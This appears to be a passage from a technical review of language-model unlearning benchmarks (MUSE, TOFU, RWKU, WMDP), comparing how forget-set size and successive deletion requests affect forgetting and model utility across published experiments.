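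Whatever the exact threshold, they chose between whole epochs, and an epoch gets longer as the forget set grows. Each update processes 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 65,536 tokens. For a forget set of $N$ tokens, an epoch therefore has

$$S = \frac{N}{65{,}536}$$

updates, which is about 12 at 0.8 million tokens and about 50 at 3.3 million. If utility crosses the threshold at update $t$, the run ends at update

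$$T_{stop} = S\left\lceil \frac{t}{S} \right\rceil$$

If utility crosses the threshold at the fifth update, the run on the smaller set ends at update 12, after 7 more harmful updates, and the run on the larger set ends at update 50, after 45 more. A method that runs for all ten epochs makes about 120 updates on the smaller set and about 500 on the larger one.

Part of the decline at larger forget-set sizes could come from less frequent utility checks. This is an inference from the published settings, and Lee and colleagues did not test it. A run can cross the threshold just before a check and overshoot very little, but the average overshoot grows in proportion to the length of the epoch. On the standard news set, gradient ascent destroyed the model's utility in a single epoch, which took about 50 seconds of computing at the 4.14 seconds per update that Lee and colleagues measured. Checking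 utility every 12 updates at every size would remove the difference in checking frequency.

### Four meanings of size

A forget set can be large in several ways, and TOFU and MUSE differ on all of them.

The number of tokens determines how much compute a run needs and, at a fixed number of epochs, how many updates the model receives. The number of people or works more closely matches how deletion requests arrive, since each person or book brings facts that the others may not share. The forget set's share of the training data affects how much the retrained model differs from the target model. The ratio of forget to retain data affects how much protection a retain-set term can give.

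| | TOFU, 1% to 10% split | MUSE news, smallest to largest | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to forget | about 1,500 to 15,000 | 0.8 million to 3.3 million | 1.1 million |
| People or works | 2 to 20 authors | articles from one broadcaster | novels from one series |
| Share of the fine-tuning data | 1% to 10% | 12–20% to about 50% | about 60% |
| Forget data to retain data | 1:99 to 1:9 | 1:2 to 2:1 | about 5:1 |

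The MUSE shares are calculated assuming that the target model trained on the forget set and both retain sets. The smallest news share is a range because it depends on whether the target model also trained on the extra articles. The last row counts only the retain data available during unlearning.

MUSE's scalability test changes three things at once. The news forget set quadruples in tokens, its share of the fine-tuning data rises to about half, and it grows relative to the retain set, which stays at 1.6 million tokens. If a method draws one retained passage for each forgotten one, as in TOFU, an epoch covers half of the retain set at the smallest forget-set size and goes through it twice at the largest. The model then trains on the same retained text repeatedly, which does little to preserve knowledge outside that text.

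Both benchmarks overstate the share of training data to be forgotten, because fine-tuning data is only a small part of what a model has learned. Merchant and Levy note that developers train foundation models on trillions of tokens. MUSE's largest request, 3.3 million tokens, is about 0.0003% of one trillion, but it has more than 200 times as many tokens as TOFU's largest standard split.

### Removing many real people at once

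A third benchmark, *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), measures size by the number of people to be forgotten. It uses 200 famous people, chosen by Wikipedia page views so that ordinary models would already know about them without fine-tuning. An unlearning method receives only the model and a person's name, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues had the model write text about the person and used that as the forget set.

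The evaluation tests facts about the person separately from related facts. A model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The evaluators test the facts to be forgotten with fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and nine kinds of adversarial prompt, such as role playing or asking in another language.

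In the main experiment, Jin and colleagues tried to remove knowledge about one person from Llama-3-8B in each run and averaged the results over 100 people. They then targeted 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 people at once. Gradient ascent began to collapse at 30 people. NPO and a related method that also trains the model on invented facts about each person failed to unlearn, and scores on both targeted and neighbouring facts stayed about the same. Training the model to answer "I do not know the answer" was the most stable method and did little harm to neighbouring knowledge.

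That stability may be a weaker result than it appears. In the single-person runs, the same refusal training cut the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions while keeping most of the facts. NPO lowered the fill-in-the-blank score to 33.4. If refusal training works the same way with 50 people, it scales well because it removes little, and teaching a model to refuse in general is easier than removing 50 separate biographies.

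The threshold of 30 people is also only approximate, because Jin and colleagues ran every experiment with one random seed and reported no error bars. Adding people adds generated text, so unless the number of updates is fixed, the amount of training rises with the number of people, as it does in TOFU.

Later papers use RWKU with forget requests of different sizes. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) unlearns one person at a time and averages over ten people, while *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten people together, using 801 passages, to make one run comparable in size with other benchmarks. RWKU scores from different papers can therefore reflect requests that differ tenfold in the number of people.

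### The coreset effect

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that unlearning a coreset, a small subset that can stand in for the whole dataset, is often enough. This is evidence against the idea that a bigger forget set makes unlearning harder. They unlearned random subsets of the forget sets in MUSE and in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and repeated each draw five times.

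The clearest result comes from the biology part of WMDP, where the usual forget set is the first 600 articles of a much larger collection. The forgetting score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model gets wrong, so guessing would score 75. Utility is accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Pal and colleagues used NPO and representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction.

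| Articles used | Epochs | RMU forgetting | RMU utility | NPO forgetting | NPO utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.4 | 58.5 | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| 600 | about 1 | 69.5 | 57.5 | 74.1 | 52.2 |
| 60 | about 10 | 72.4 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 50.7 |
| 30 | about 20 | 72.0 | 56.7 | 72.5 | 54.1 |

Thirty articles do about as well as 600. With RMU even six articles come close, but only after more than 70 epochs.

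Pal and colleagues increased the number of epochs in proportion as they cut the number of articles, so every NPO run in the table makes 140 updates. The TOFU and NPO papers instead let the number of updates grow with the forget set. With the updates fixed, a twentyfold change in the amount of data moves NPO's utility by less than four points, with no consistent direction, so on this benchmark, at least, the amount of data matters little by itself.

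On the news half of MUSE, however, Pal and colleagues ran NPO for ten epochs on the full forget set, five epochs on a random tenth of it, and twelve epochs on a random twentieth. The two smaller runs therefore processed only about 5% and 6% as much forget-set text in total, respectively, as the full run.

| MUSE news, NPO | Verbatim overlap | Score on forget-set questions | Privacy leakage | Utility |
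|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| Full forget set | 0.0 | 48.0 | 107.4 | 37.9 |
| Random 10% | 20.5 | 42.3 | −99.6 | 38.5 |
| Random 5% | 7.4 | 34.3 | −76.4 | 32.8 |

Utility is about as low after the short runs as after the long one, so the number of updates cannot fully explain the damage either. Perhaps the longer run also trained on more retained text and recovered some of the lost utility.

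The verbatim and question scores support the coreset effect, since unlearning with a small subset brings them at least as close to the retrained model's scores as unlearning with the full set, but privacy leakage on news does not. After unlearning a random tenth, leakage is −99.6, no better than before unlearning, so an outsider can still recognise the deleted articles as training data. This is presumably because the other nine tenths were not used in unlearning and kept their low loss. The problem is milder with RMU, whose leakage on news goes from 1.8 with the full set to −38.9 with a tenth. On the books, leakage with a tenth is about the same as with the full set for both methods.

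Unlearning a subset may therefore stop a model from talking about a body of text without hiding that the model was trained on it. Subset unlearning can also be easier to undo. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on 600 unrelated examples, such as school mathematics problems, the hazardous knowledge came back, in some cases faster and more fully in models that had unlearned only a subset than in those that had unlearned the full set. Adversarial prompts worked about equally well against both kinds of model.

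Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to redundancy. They had a language model pick out the biology and chemistry words in the forget set, then unlearned on those words alone for 300 epochs, which reproduced most of the forgetting. A random 5% of the articles contains about 14% of these words. After unlearning on the full set, the subset or the keywords, the model answered biology prompts with gibberish, which suggests that all three disrupt the whole topic rather than remove particular articles. On WMDP, more elaborate ways of choosing the subset, such as by the size of each article's gradient, did not beat random choice by more than the usual variation between draws.

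The number of tokens is a poor measure of difficulty when the texts overlap. Three million tokens of BBC news share a style and many subjects, so much of the set may add little to what the first part covers. If so, the loss of utility in MUSE's scalability test may come more from how the methods train on a longer forget set than from any extra knowledge they have to remove.

A forget set of unrelated people should behave differently. Unlearning Stephen King probably does little to make a model forget a footballer, and Pal and colleagues expect the effect to shrink when the examples are independent of each other. TOFU would be a natural test because its fictitious authors share a template but not facts. Pal and colleagues left it out because they found that its p-values distinguish poorly between methods when they are above 0.1. For requests from separate people, the number of people may well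 be the better measure of size. RWKU's collapse at 30 people is some evidence for that, though its design cannot separate the number of people from the amount of text.

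## The MUSE test of successive requests

MUSE's scalability test removes up to 3.3 million tokens of BBC news in a single run. Its sustainability test removes the same amount in four successive runs. Several later papers repeat the sustainability test, with results that range from almost no loss of utility to complete collapse.

### The procedure

Lee and colleagues justify the test with a legal example. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as they summarise it, a company has 30 days to carry out a deletion request. If Bob asks a company to remove his data 31 days after Alice does, the company must have finished removing Alice's data by then, so it has to unlearn Bob's data from a model it has already altered.

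To simulate successive deletion requests, Lee and colleagues cut the enlarged news forget set into four separate folds of about 0.8 million tokens each. They unlearn the first fold from the target model, the second fold from the resulting model, and so on to the fourth. They measure utility after each request.

Let $M_k$ be the model after request $k$ and $m$ any score. MUSE defines sustainability as the trend in

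$$m(M_1),\; m(M_2),\; \dots,\; m(M_K)$$

as $k$ increases, with $K = 4$ in the experiment. The definition sets no threshold and produces no single number, so readers have to judge a method by the slope of its curve. It covers any metric that matters to data owners, which ought to include word-for-word recall of the forget set and privacy leakage. The one metric that Lee and colleagues track over the four requests, however, is utility, which they elsewhere list among the concerns of the company running the model. The definition would therefore let an evaluator check whether earlier requests stay forgotten, but the published test does not check it.

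Lee and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and versions of each with a retain-set term. Utility tended to fall significantly as requests accumulated, and they concluded that current methods cannot yet handle successive requests. They present the results as curves, without a table of values. Their introduction extends the finding to task vectors, a method that trains the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting weight change, but the curves cover only gradient ascent and NPO.

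If the settings were the same as in the main experiment, any decline after the first fold must come from the four variants with a retain-set term, as in the scalability test.

### What the 2024 test leaves open

Klochkov (2025) points out in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* that Lee and colleagues do not explain when the run for each request should stop. Their main experiment ends a run once utility falls below the retrained model's. If they kept that rule, every variant would start the second, third and fourth requests already below the threshold and, unless utility recovered, stop after one epoch.

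The choice of rule greatly affects how much the model is trained. One epoch on a fold is about 12 updates. NPO with the KL term ran for ten epochs in the main experiment, so under the original rule it would make about 120 updates on the first fold and 12 on each of the others, or roughly 160 in total. With ten epochs for every request, the total would be about 490. A steep fall in utility after 160 updates would be much stronger evidence against NPO than the same fall after 490.

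The utility curve also does not show whether the first fold stays forgotten. It could be flat even if later unlearning restored the model's knowledge of that fold.

A single sequence of folds cannot separate the effect of a fold's position from the effect of its content. Random folds from one broadcaster should be similar, which limits the problem, but one fold can still be atypical. Four sequences, with each fold appearing once in each position, would be enough to separate the two effects.

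Each step of a sequence needs its own retrained model, but MUSE supplies only one. That model is trained on the retain set alone, so it is the right reference only after the fourth request. Three more retrained models, each requiring about five epochs of fine-tuning, would cover the first three requests.

Without those models, damage to articles still awaiting deletion goes unnoticed. Such damage is likely, since Pal and colleagues found that unlearning a random tenth of the news set removed about as much knowledge of the whole set as unlearning all of it. The first fold is a quarter of the set, so the model may lose much of what the second request covers before that request arrives, in which case further training harms the model for little gain.

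### New methods on the same four folds

Researchers who propose a new method often rerun the four-fold test to compare it with older ones. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) introduces SimNPO, a version of NPO that drops the comparison with the model before unlearning. Over successive news requests, SimNPO did better than NPO on both sets of questions, scoring lower on the forget set and higher on the retain set. One possible reason is that NPO's weight resets at the start of each request, whereas SimNPO's depends only on how probable the text is now, so SimNPO should apply a weaker update to text that an earlier request has already made unlikely.

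*UNDIAL* (2024) presents a method that trains the model to imitate its own output, but with the scores of memorised words lowered. Its utility stayed above 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1) throughout the sequence, while the utility of every baseline, including those with a retain-set term, fell close to zero. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that works on the model's probabilities for each next word, and also claims better utility than its baselines over the four requests.

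*BLADE* (2026) reports the sharpest contrast between one request and several. Its strongest competitor on MUSE news was PDU, a constrained-optimisation method, which beat BLADE in the single-run evaluation. In the sequential test, PDU's overall score, a harmonic mean, fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two requests, and BLADE came out ahead. Choosing a method by the single-run ranking would therefore have meant choosing the one that failed on the second request. PDU's score also fell to 0.005 when it had to remove four times as much data in one run, so repetition may not be the only cause.

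All of these comparisons were run by researchers testing their own method, who tend to tune it more than the baselines. The results are therefore better evidence that a decline can be avoided than of how badly the older methods perform.

### Regularizing on a larger body of text

Klochkov tried to change the outcome for an old method as well as a new one. He computed the KL term on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with just under a billion tokens, instead of on MUSE's retain set. Each update draws a fresh batch from OpenWebText, whereas MUSE's much smaller retain set must be reused for all four requests.

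His new method is a "mean teacher", which keeps a second copy of the model that slowly follows the one being trained. The KL term keeps the model close to this moving copy instead of a fixed starting point. For forgetting, he uses the loss $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the next word in the forget-set text. Its gradient is large when the model is nearly certain of the word and shrinks as $p$ approaches zero.

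Because MUSE has no stopping rule for the sequence, Klochkov gave each request as many updates as the method had needed on the full news set, which in his setup was 200 for NPO with the KL term and 400 for the mean teacher. He gives the full set as 3.3 million tokens, so each fold received about four times as many passes as the full set had, which made the test demanding. Both methods preserved utility well over the four requests, and he concludes that using more regularization text matters a great deal. As with the 2024 test, he presents the results as curves.

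His single-run results on the news set help to interpret this. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Verbatim overlap | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 56.3 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| Retrained model | 21.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | not measured |
| NPO with KL term on OpenWebText | 0.0 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 39.1 |
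| Mean teacher with a quadratic KL term on OpenWebText | 8.4 | 40.0 | 50.8 | 31.0 |

NPO with the KL term on MUSE's own retain set finished at 45.4 on retain-set questions, about five points lower than with OpenWebText. Besides changing the regularization text, Klochkov weighted the forgetting loss at 0.05 relative to the KL term, raised the learning rate gradually at the start, and stopped each single run when verbatim overlap reached the retrained model's level. Any of these changes could help protect utility. An experiment that changed only the regularization text would show how much of the improvement is due to that text.

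The table also shows two ways a flat utility curve can mislead. NPO stopped the model from reciting the articles, but the model could still answer most questions about them, so NPO preserved utility partly by removing less knowledge. The mean teacher removed more knowledge and kept its retain-set score, but lost nine points on MMLU. Klochkov ran this version of the mean teacher on the four folds. MUSE's utility score would not reflect any loss of general knowledge that built up over the sequence.

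### A contrastive term at two weights

The most detailed figures for the four folds come from Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*. They add a contrastive term to existing unlearning losses to push the model's internal representation of forget-set text away from that of retained text, hoping that later updates to one will disturb the other less. They ran SimNPO without the term, with the term at its default weight of 1, and with it at 0.3. The target model's utility on this scale is about 0.55.

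| After request | Utility, SimNPO | Utility, term at weight 1 | Utility, term at weight 0.3 | Forget score, SimNPO | Forget score, term at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.423 | 0.473 | 0.556 | 0.839 |
| 2 | 0.406 | 0.405 | 0.415 | 0.807 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.441 | 0.103 | 0.801 | 0.713 |
| 4 | 0.298 | 0.410 | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.604 |

Tang and Khanna report that SimNPO's utility falls by 37.1% over the sequence, or by 3.0% with the term at weight 1. Both percentages are measured from the model after the first request. Measured from the target model, the losses are about 46% without the term and about 26% with it. With the term, the first request lowers utility by nearly 0.13, compared with 0.08 for SimNPO alone, but the next three requests lower it very little.

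SimNPO loses utility unevenly, so a constant percentage loss per request would describe this sequence poorly. Utility barely changes between the second and third requests, and the fourth accounts for about two thirds of the decline after the first request. Small changes in the table may be noise, because the confidence interval around the target model's utility is wide. The drop from 0.414 to 0.298 is too large to dismiss as noise, though it comes from a single sequence with one order of folds.

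The forget score is based on how far several measures of memorisation have moved from the target model's value towards the retrained model's. For example, if the target model scores 0.64 on forget-set questions, the retrained model 0.33 and the unlearned model 0.485, progress on that measure is 0.5. Tang and Khanna cap progress on each measure at 1 and take the harmonic mean, so a model is not penalised for overshooting the retrained model. SimNPO has a perfect forget score after the fourth request but also its worst utility, so some of the apparent forgetting is probably general damage to the model.

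With the term at weight 1, the forgetting score falls from 0.839 to 0.604 over the successive requests, so the steadier utility comes partly from unlearning less. Tang and Khanna combine the two scores with another harmonic mean and get 0.489 with the term and 0.460 without it after four requests. Applying the same formula to the earlier rows gives 0.56 with the term and 0.51 without it after the first request, 0.53 and 0.54 after the second, and 0.54 and 0.55 after the third. By that measure the two methods perform about the same, although their utility curves are very different.

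The results for weight 0.3 are the most worrying. For two requests it performs about as well as SimNPO alone, but at the third its utility falls from 0.415 to 0.103. This drop could not be predicted from the first two scores. Single-request tests on TOFU had made 0.3 look attractive, because a classifier rated the model's answers to forget-set questions as more coherent than at weight 1 (0.887 against 0.585), and the deleted facts were harder to restore by further training.

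Tang and Khanna infer that weakening the contrastive term makes erosion worse, and that repeated requests need the full weight. One of their own results complicates this: removing the term altogether gives a final utility of 0.298, well above the 0.061 at weight 0.3. A weak term may disturb the model's representations without separating them, or the low score may be due to chance. Repeating each sequence with several random seeds would help show which. Tang and Khanna did this for single requests on TOFU and found that scores varied little between seeds, but a sequence has more steps that can go wrong.

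### Scoring the first forget set again

Merchant and Levy remeasure question-answering on the first forget set as later requests arrive, which the original test does not do. Their method leaves the large model unaltered and steers it with two small ones. Training the small forget-set model on later folds could therefore overwrite what it learned from the first, and the large model would then begin to answer questions about the first fold again.

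They report strong performance on the sequential test, but they combine the forget-set and retain-set scores into one distance from the retrained model, with the target model's distance set at 100%. This can hide which score changed. On MUSE's published news scores, the target model is about 31 points from the retrained model, with nearly all of the difference on the forget set. A model that matched the retrained model on the forget set but lost 31 of its 55 points of utility would also score 100%. Separate curves for the two scores would be more useful to a company that has to satisfy both Alice and its customers.

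*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and intervenes on the features associated with the forget set. It offers two ways to combine requests for the four news folds. One updates the feature scores as if all the requests so far formed a single growing forget set. The other selects features for each request separately and takes the union of the selections. The union should protect earlier deletions, because later requests never remove features from it. But it can only grow, so the intervention may affect more and more ordinary text.

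### How much depends on method, data and tuning

Papers report conflicting results for the same methods. NPO with a retain-set term declines in the MUSE paper, and the regularized baselines in *UNDIAL* fall almost to zero, but Klochkov's NPO with a KL term holds up well on the same four folds. UNDIAL keeps utility above 0.4 after four requests in its own paper, but Tang and Khanna measured only 0.363 after a single request on MUSE news. Differences in stopping rules, loss weights and regularization text are evidently enough to reverse a conclusion about whether a method can handle successive requests.

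The news corpus also makes the test unusually hard. According to *BLADE*, the word-frequency profiles of MUSE's news forget and retain sets have a similarity of 0.957 out of 1, compared with 0.391 for the books and 0.172 for TOFU's 1% split. Because the news sets are so alike, each request is likely to damage what the model should retain. Four requests about unrelated subjects might do less harm per request or might spread the harm more widely, but which is true cannot be determined from random folds of BBC news.

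*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that MUSE news cannot support robust conclusions because its questions cover only a tiny part of the text that a method unlearns. The paper found 454 forget-set sentences that shared words with an answer. Even at 40 tokens a sentence, that is about 18,000 tokens, or roughly 2% of a single fold. This low coverage weakens any claim that a fold has been forgotten. It weakens the evidence of damage less, because a model that can no longer answer a small sample of retain-set questions has clearly lost something.

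The 2024 finding is therefore best read as a result about gradient ascent and NPO under MUSE's settings. Klochkov's runs are good evidence that NPO need not lose much utility over four requests. No one has yet shown that any method can keep utility near the retrained model's level while forgetting all four folds. Tang and Khanna's best sequence ends at a utility of 0.41, compared with 0.55 for the retrained model, and its forgetting was still weakening when the requests stopped.

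## Removing data in steps compared with removing it all at once

Repetition caused the fall in utility over MUSE's four requests only if removing the same data another way, to the same degree of forgetting, would have reduced utility less. Three comparisons can test this, and each isolates a different factor.

### Three comparisons

Let $u(M)$ be the utility of a model $M$, and let $M_1, \dots, M_T$ be the models left after each request. To compare sequential with joint unlearning, one sets the last of these beside the model that loses all the data in a single run. The volume is the same on both sides, so the gap

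$$u(M_{joint}) - u(M_T)$$

measures the cost of doing the job in pieces. A negative gap would mean that the pieces were cheaper.

Comparing sequential with independent unlearning measures what earlier requests do to a later one. In the sequence, request $t$ costs

$$\delta_t^{seq} = u(M_{t-1}) - u(M_t)$$

and from a fresh copy of the target model it costs

$$\delta_t^{ind} = u(M_0) - u\big(U(M_0, D_t)\big)$$

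The data are identical and only the starting model differs. Adding up the costs of the whole sequence gives

$$u(M_0) - u(M_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t^{ind} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\delta_t^{seq} - \delta_t^{ind}\right)$$

The independent drops in utility would occur even if the requests had no effect on each other. Only the excess drops, in the right-hand sum, come from interaction between requests. Utility can therefore fall steeply with little or no interaction.

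The remaining comparison is between each $M_t$ and a model retrained without any of the data removed so far. It shows how far the sequence has drifted from perfect unlearning but not why, since the drift could come from the volume of data removed, the repeated removals, or a method that was already poor at the first request. The retrained model also shows how much forgetting to aim for. On TOFU's 10% split with Llama-2-7B, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* reports word overlap on the forget set of 0.381 for the retrained model and 0.908 for the target model. The retrained model scores no lower on the retain set.

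All three comparisons are misleading if the models being compared have forgotten to different degrees, because deeper unlearning usually reduces utility more. Tang and Khanna's steadier curve on MUSE, for example, came partly from forgetting less. The models can also differ in the amount of training, the batch size and the particular texts removed.

### Five requests at matched forgetting

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2025) reports two of these comparisons. The paper's main purpose is to introduce a method that limits which weights each request changes, but these two comparisons use an older method, NPO with retain-set gradient descent. Both split TOFU data into five requests of four authors each, which together are the same size as the 10% split.

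For the independent comparison, learning rates were tuned so that word overlap on the forget set was about the same whether requests were applied in sequence or each to a fresh copy of the model. Each request still lowered utility more in the sequence than on a fresh copy, and the gap grew as requests continued. An appendix compares the sequence with joint removal, again at matched word overlap. Removing all the data requested so far in one run lowered utility only mildly as the number of requests grew, while the sequence lost utility much faster.

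The number of updates probably doesn't explain the difference. With the paper's usual settings for TOFU (a batch size of 32 and five epochs), five requests of 80 pairs get roughly 60 updates in total, about the same as one request of 400 pairs. But the learning rates differ, so an update may change the model more in one case than in the other.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In plain accumulation, every request does some damage to the model. In what they call cascading degradation, unlearning one group of authors also lowers the probability that the model gives to data about authors whose removal has not yet been requested. Those data are already partly forgotten when their turn comes, but the method trains on them as if they were intact. They measured the model's probability on each group just before its turn and confirmed that it had dropped substantially.

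For gradient ascent on a logistic model, the size of each example's push on the weights is proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability of the correct answer. A well-remembered example with $\pi = 0.95$ pushes with a force of 0.05. If an earlier request has already cut its probability to 0.5, it pushes with a force of 0.5, ten times as hard. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a result along these lines. Suppose two requests contain $n$ matching examples each, with the same labels and similar inputs. After $k$ steps on the later request,

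$$\|\Delta\theta_{seq}\| > \|\Delta\theta_{ind}\| + kC\sqrt{n}$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during that request, the norm measures how much the change alters the model's scores on the data, and $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data.

Because the proof holds the number of steps fixed, it shows only that the same unlearning procedure moves the model further when it follows a related request, not that the same degree of forgetting does more damage. A developer who stopped as soon as the data were forgotten would take fewer steps the second time. NPO does not automatically correct for the extra movement either if its weight resets with each request.

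The experiment matches the models on forgetting, but it does so by word overlap, which is a coarse measure. An unlearned model can keep an overlap near the retrained model's 0.38 even when it assigns the right answers a far lower probability than a retrained model would. The sequential models may therefore have forgotten more than the independent ones at the same overlap. If so, part of the extra damage would come from unnecessary forgetting, which fits the paper's own account of the damage as over-unlearning.

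If cascading degradation is real, related requests should do more harm than unrelated ones. Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested this by alternating requests to remove MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter text. After a first news request, a Harry Potter request lowered utility only slightly. The third request was for news again, and the older methods lost a lot of utility. This supports the explanation, though some of the loss could be due to the request coming third rather than second.

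### 128 passages at once or in four chunks

Three years earlier, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had reached the opposite conclusion, that unlearning data in sequence worked better than unlearning it all at once. They used gradient ascent with no retain-set term on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, an 825 GB collection of text. The passages to forget were 200 tokens long and came from a public set of Pile passages that are fairly easy to extract from a model.

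Jang and colleagues stopped each run according to what the model still remembered. Their main measure, memorization accuracy, is the share of tokens in a passage $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that the model would predict correctly from the tokens before them:

$$MA(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \mathbb{1}\left\{\arg\max p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) = x_i\right\}$$

The other measure estimates how often the model reproduces runs of ten tokens from the rest of the passage when given its start. The passages count as forgotten once the model's averages on both measures fall below its averages on text it has never seen. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the threshold for memorization accuracy was 33.3%. This rule needs no retrained model, so a company could apply it in practice.

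They measured utility as average accuracy on nine benchmarks of language, common sense and science. Each figure below is the mean over five random draws of passages, and the last column averages the individual runs listed in the paper's appendix.

| Model size | Before unlearning | 32 passages at once | 128 passages at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 43.4 | 39.9 | 35.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.8 | 49.7 | 44.1 |
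| 2.7 billion | 52.3 | 51.9 | 44.4 |

Since unlearning 32 passages did so little damage to the larger models, Jang and colleagues divided the 128 passages into four chunks of 32 and unlearned each chunk until it reached the threshold. Average accuracy hardly fell. Chunks that the model had forgotten stayed forgotten, and it forgot the later chunks much faster than the first. The stepwise and all-at-once runs used the same passages, which matters because removing some texts lowers accuracy far more than removing others. In a separate test, ten epochs of unlearning on eight passages lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when they were emails and by 4.5 points when they were patent backgrounds.

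However, the joint runs were a weak baseline because they forgot more than they needed to. At 1.3 billion parameters, they ended with an average memorization accuracy of 24.2%, well below the threshold, whereas the single runs on 32 passages ended at 30.4%. The averages also hide large differences between draws. Of the five joint runs on the largest model, three kept between 48.4 and 50.2 points and two fell to 34.8 and 38.7. In the worst run, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 62.2% to 0.4%.

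Batch size also differed. Smaller batches had damaged the model, so Jang and colleagues set the batch size to the number of passages, which makes each pass over the data one update. The joint runs at 1.3 billion parameters made 6 to 9 updates, and the runs on 32 passages made 13 to 15. The first chunk of a sequence presumably got more updates than an entire joint run, so the sequence's better result cannot be due to less training.

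Average accuracy on the nine benchmarks can also understate the damage from unlearning. When the smallest model unlearned 32 passages, it lost 3.5 points of average accuracy. Over the same runs, its score on four dialogue tests fell from 9.4 to 2.6, and its perplexity on the Pile, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 18 to 578. The sequential comparison uses only the nine-benchmark average, so similar damage could have gone unnoticed.

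### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Jang and colleagues | Wuerkaixi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text to forget | 128 passages from the original training | questions and answers about 20 invented authors, added by fine-tuning |
| Method | gradient ascent alone | NPO with retain-set gradient descent |
| Length of each run | until the chunk meets a threshold | fixed number of epochs, learning rate tuned to match word overlap |
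| Utility | accuracy on nine general benchmarks | harmonic mean of scores on TOFU's retained questions and on general text |
| Less damaging | four steps | one run |

Both groups found that unlearning one set of data weakens the model's memory of the next. Jang and colleagues stopped each run at a threshold, so this partial forgetting shortened later runs and preserved the model's utility. But Wuerkaixi and colleagues gave every request a full run, and the partial forgetting led to over-unlearning. On this reading, much of the damage that Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute to repetition comes from not adjusting the training to how much is left to forget.

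That is an inference, because neither group varied the stopping rule alone. The joint runs also differed. Jang and colleagues had no retain-set term to keep one large run from collapsing, so any alternative looked good by comparison. Whether sequential unlearning does better or worse than joint unlearning therefore depends partly on how badly the joint run goes.

The choice of threshold also matters. *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that its new method outperforms competing methods both in a single batch and in sequence. It also proposes a stricter test of forgetting, which uses the probability of every token, whereas Jang and colleagues' measures only check what the model would output. A stricter test would lengthen each run and might remove some of the advantage of removing data in four chunks.

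### Losses that add, multiply or grow

In Ren and colleagues' example, losses of 3% per request compound. If each request instead takes the same amount, 3% of the original utility, the losses add. With $\rho$ for the loss per request, the two curves are

$$u_T = u_0(1-\rho)^T \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_T = u_0(1 - \rho T)$$

| Requests | Share of utility left if losses multiply | Share left if losses add | Difference |
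|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.700 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.544 | 0.400 | 0.144 |

For small losses, the two curves differ by roughly $\rho^2 T(T-1)/2$, so the gap grows with about the square of the number of requests. It is half a percentage point after four requests and does not reach 8% until about the fifteenth. The confidence interval around the MUSE target model's utility of 55.2 extends about 8% in either direction, so a four-request test cannot tell the curves apart, even though they predict very different utility after twenty requests.

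Real losses may follow neither curve. Wuerkaixi and colleagues list the utility of Phi-1.5 after each of the five TOFU requests. Each percentage in this table is the loss as a share of the utility left after the previous request.

| After request | Utility, NPO | Loss | Utility, preference optimization | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | | 0.524 | |
| 1 | 0.482 | 7.9% | 0.504 | 3.7% |
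| 2 | 0.447 | 7.3% | 0.443 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 0.381 | 14.7% | 0.360 | 18.7% |
| 4 | 0.309 | 19.1% | 0.341 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.184 | 40.4% | 0.336 | 1.4% |

Both methods include gradient descent on the retain set. NPO lost utility at an increasing rate, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues halved the learning rate after every request to prevent collapse. A constant percentage loss, estimated from the first two requests, would have left utility at 0.35 after the fifth, nearly twice the actual figure. Preference optimization's losses slowed almost to nothing by the end, possibly because the learning rate was by then a sixteenth of its starting value.

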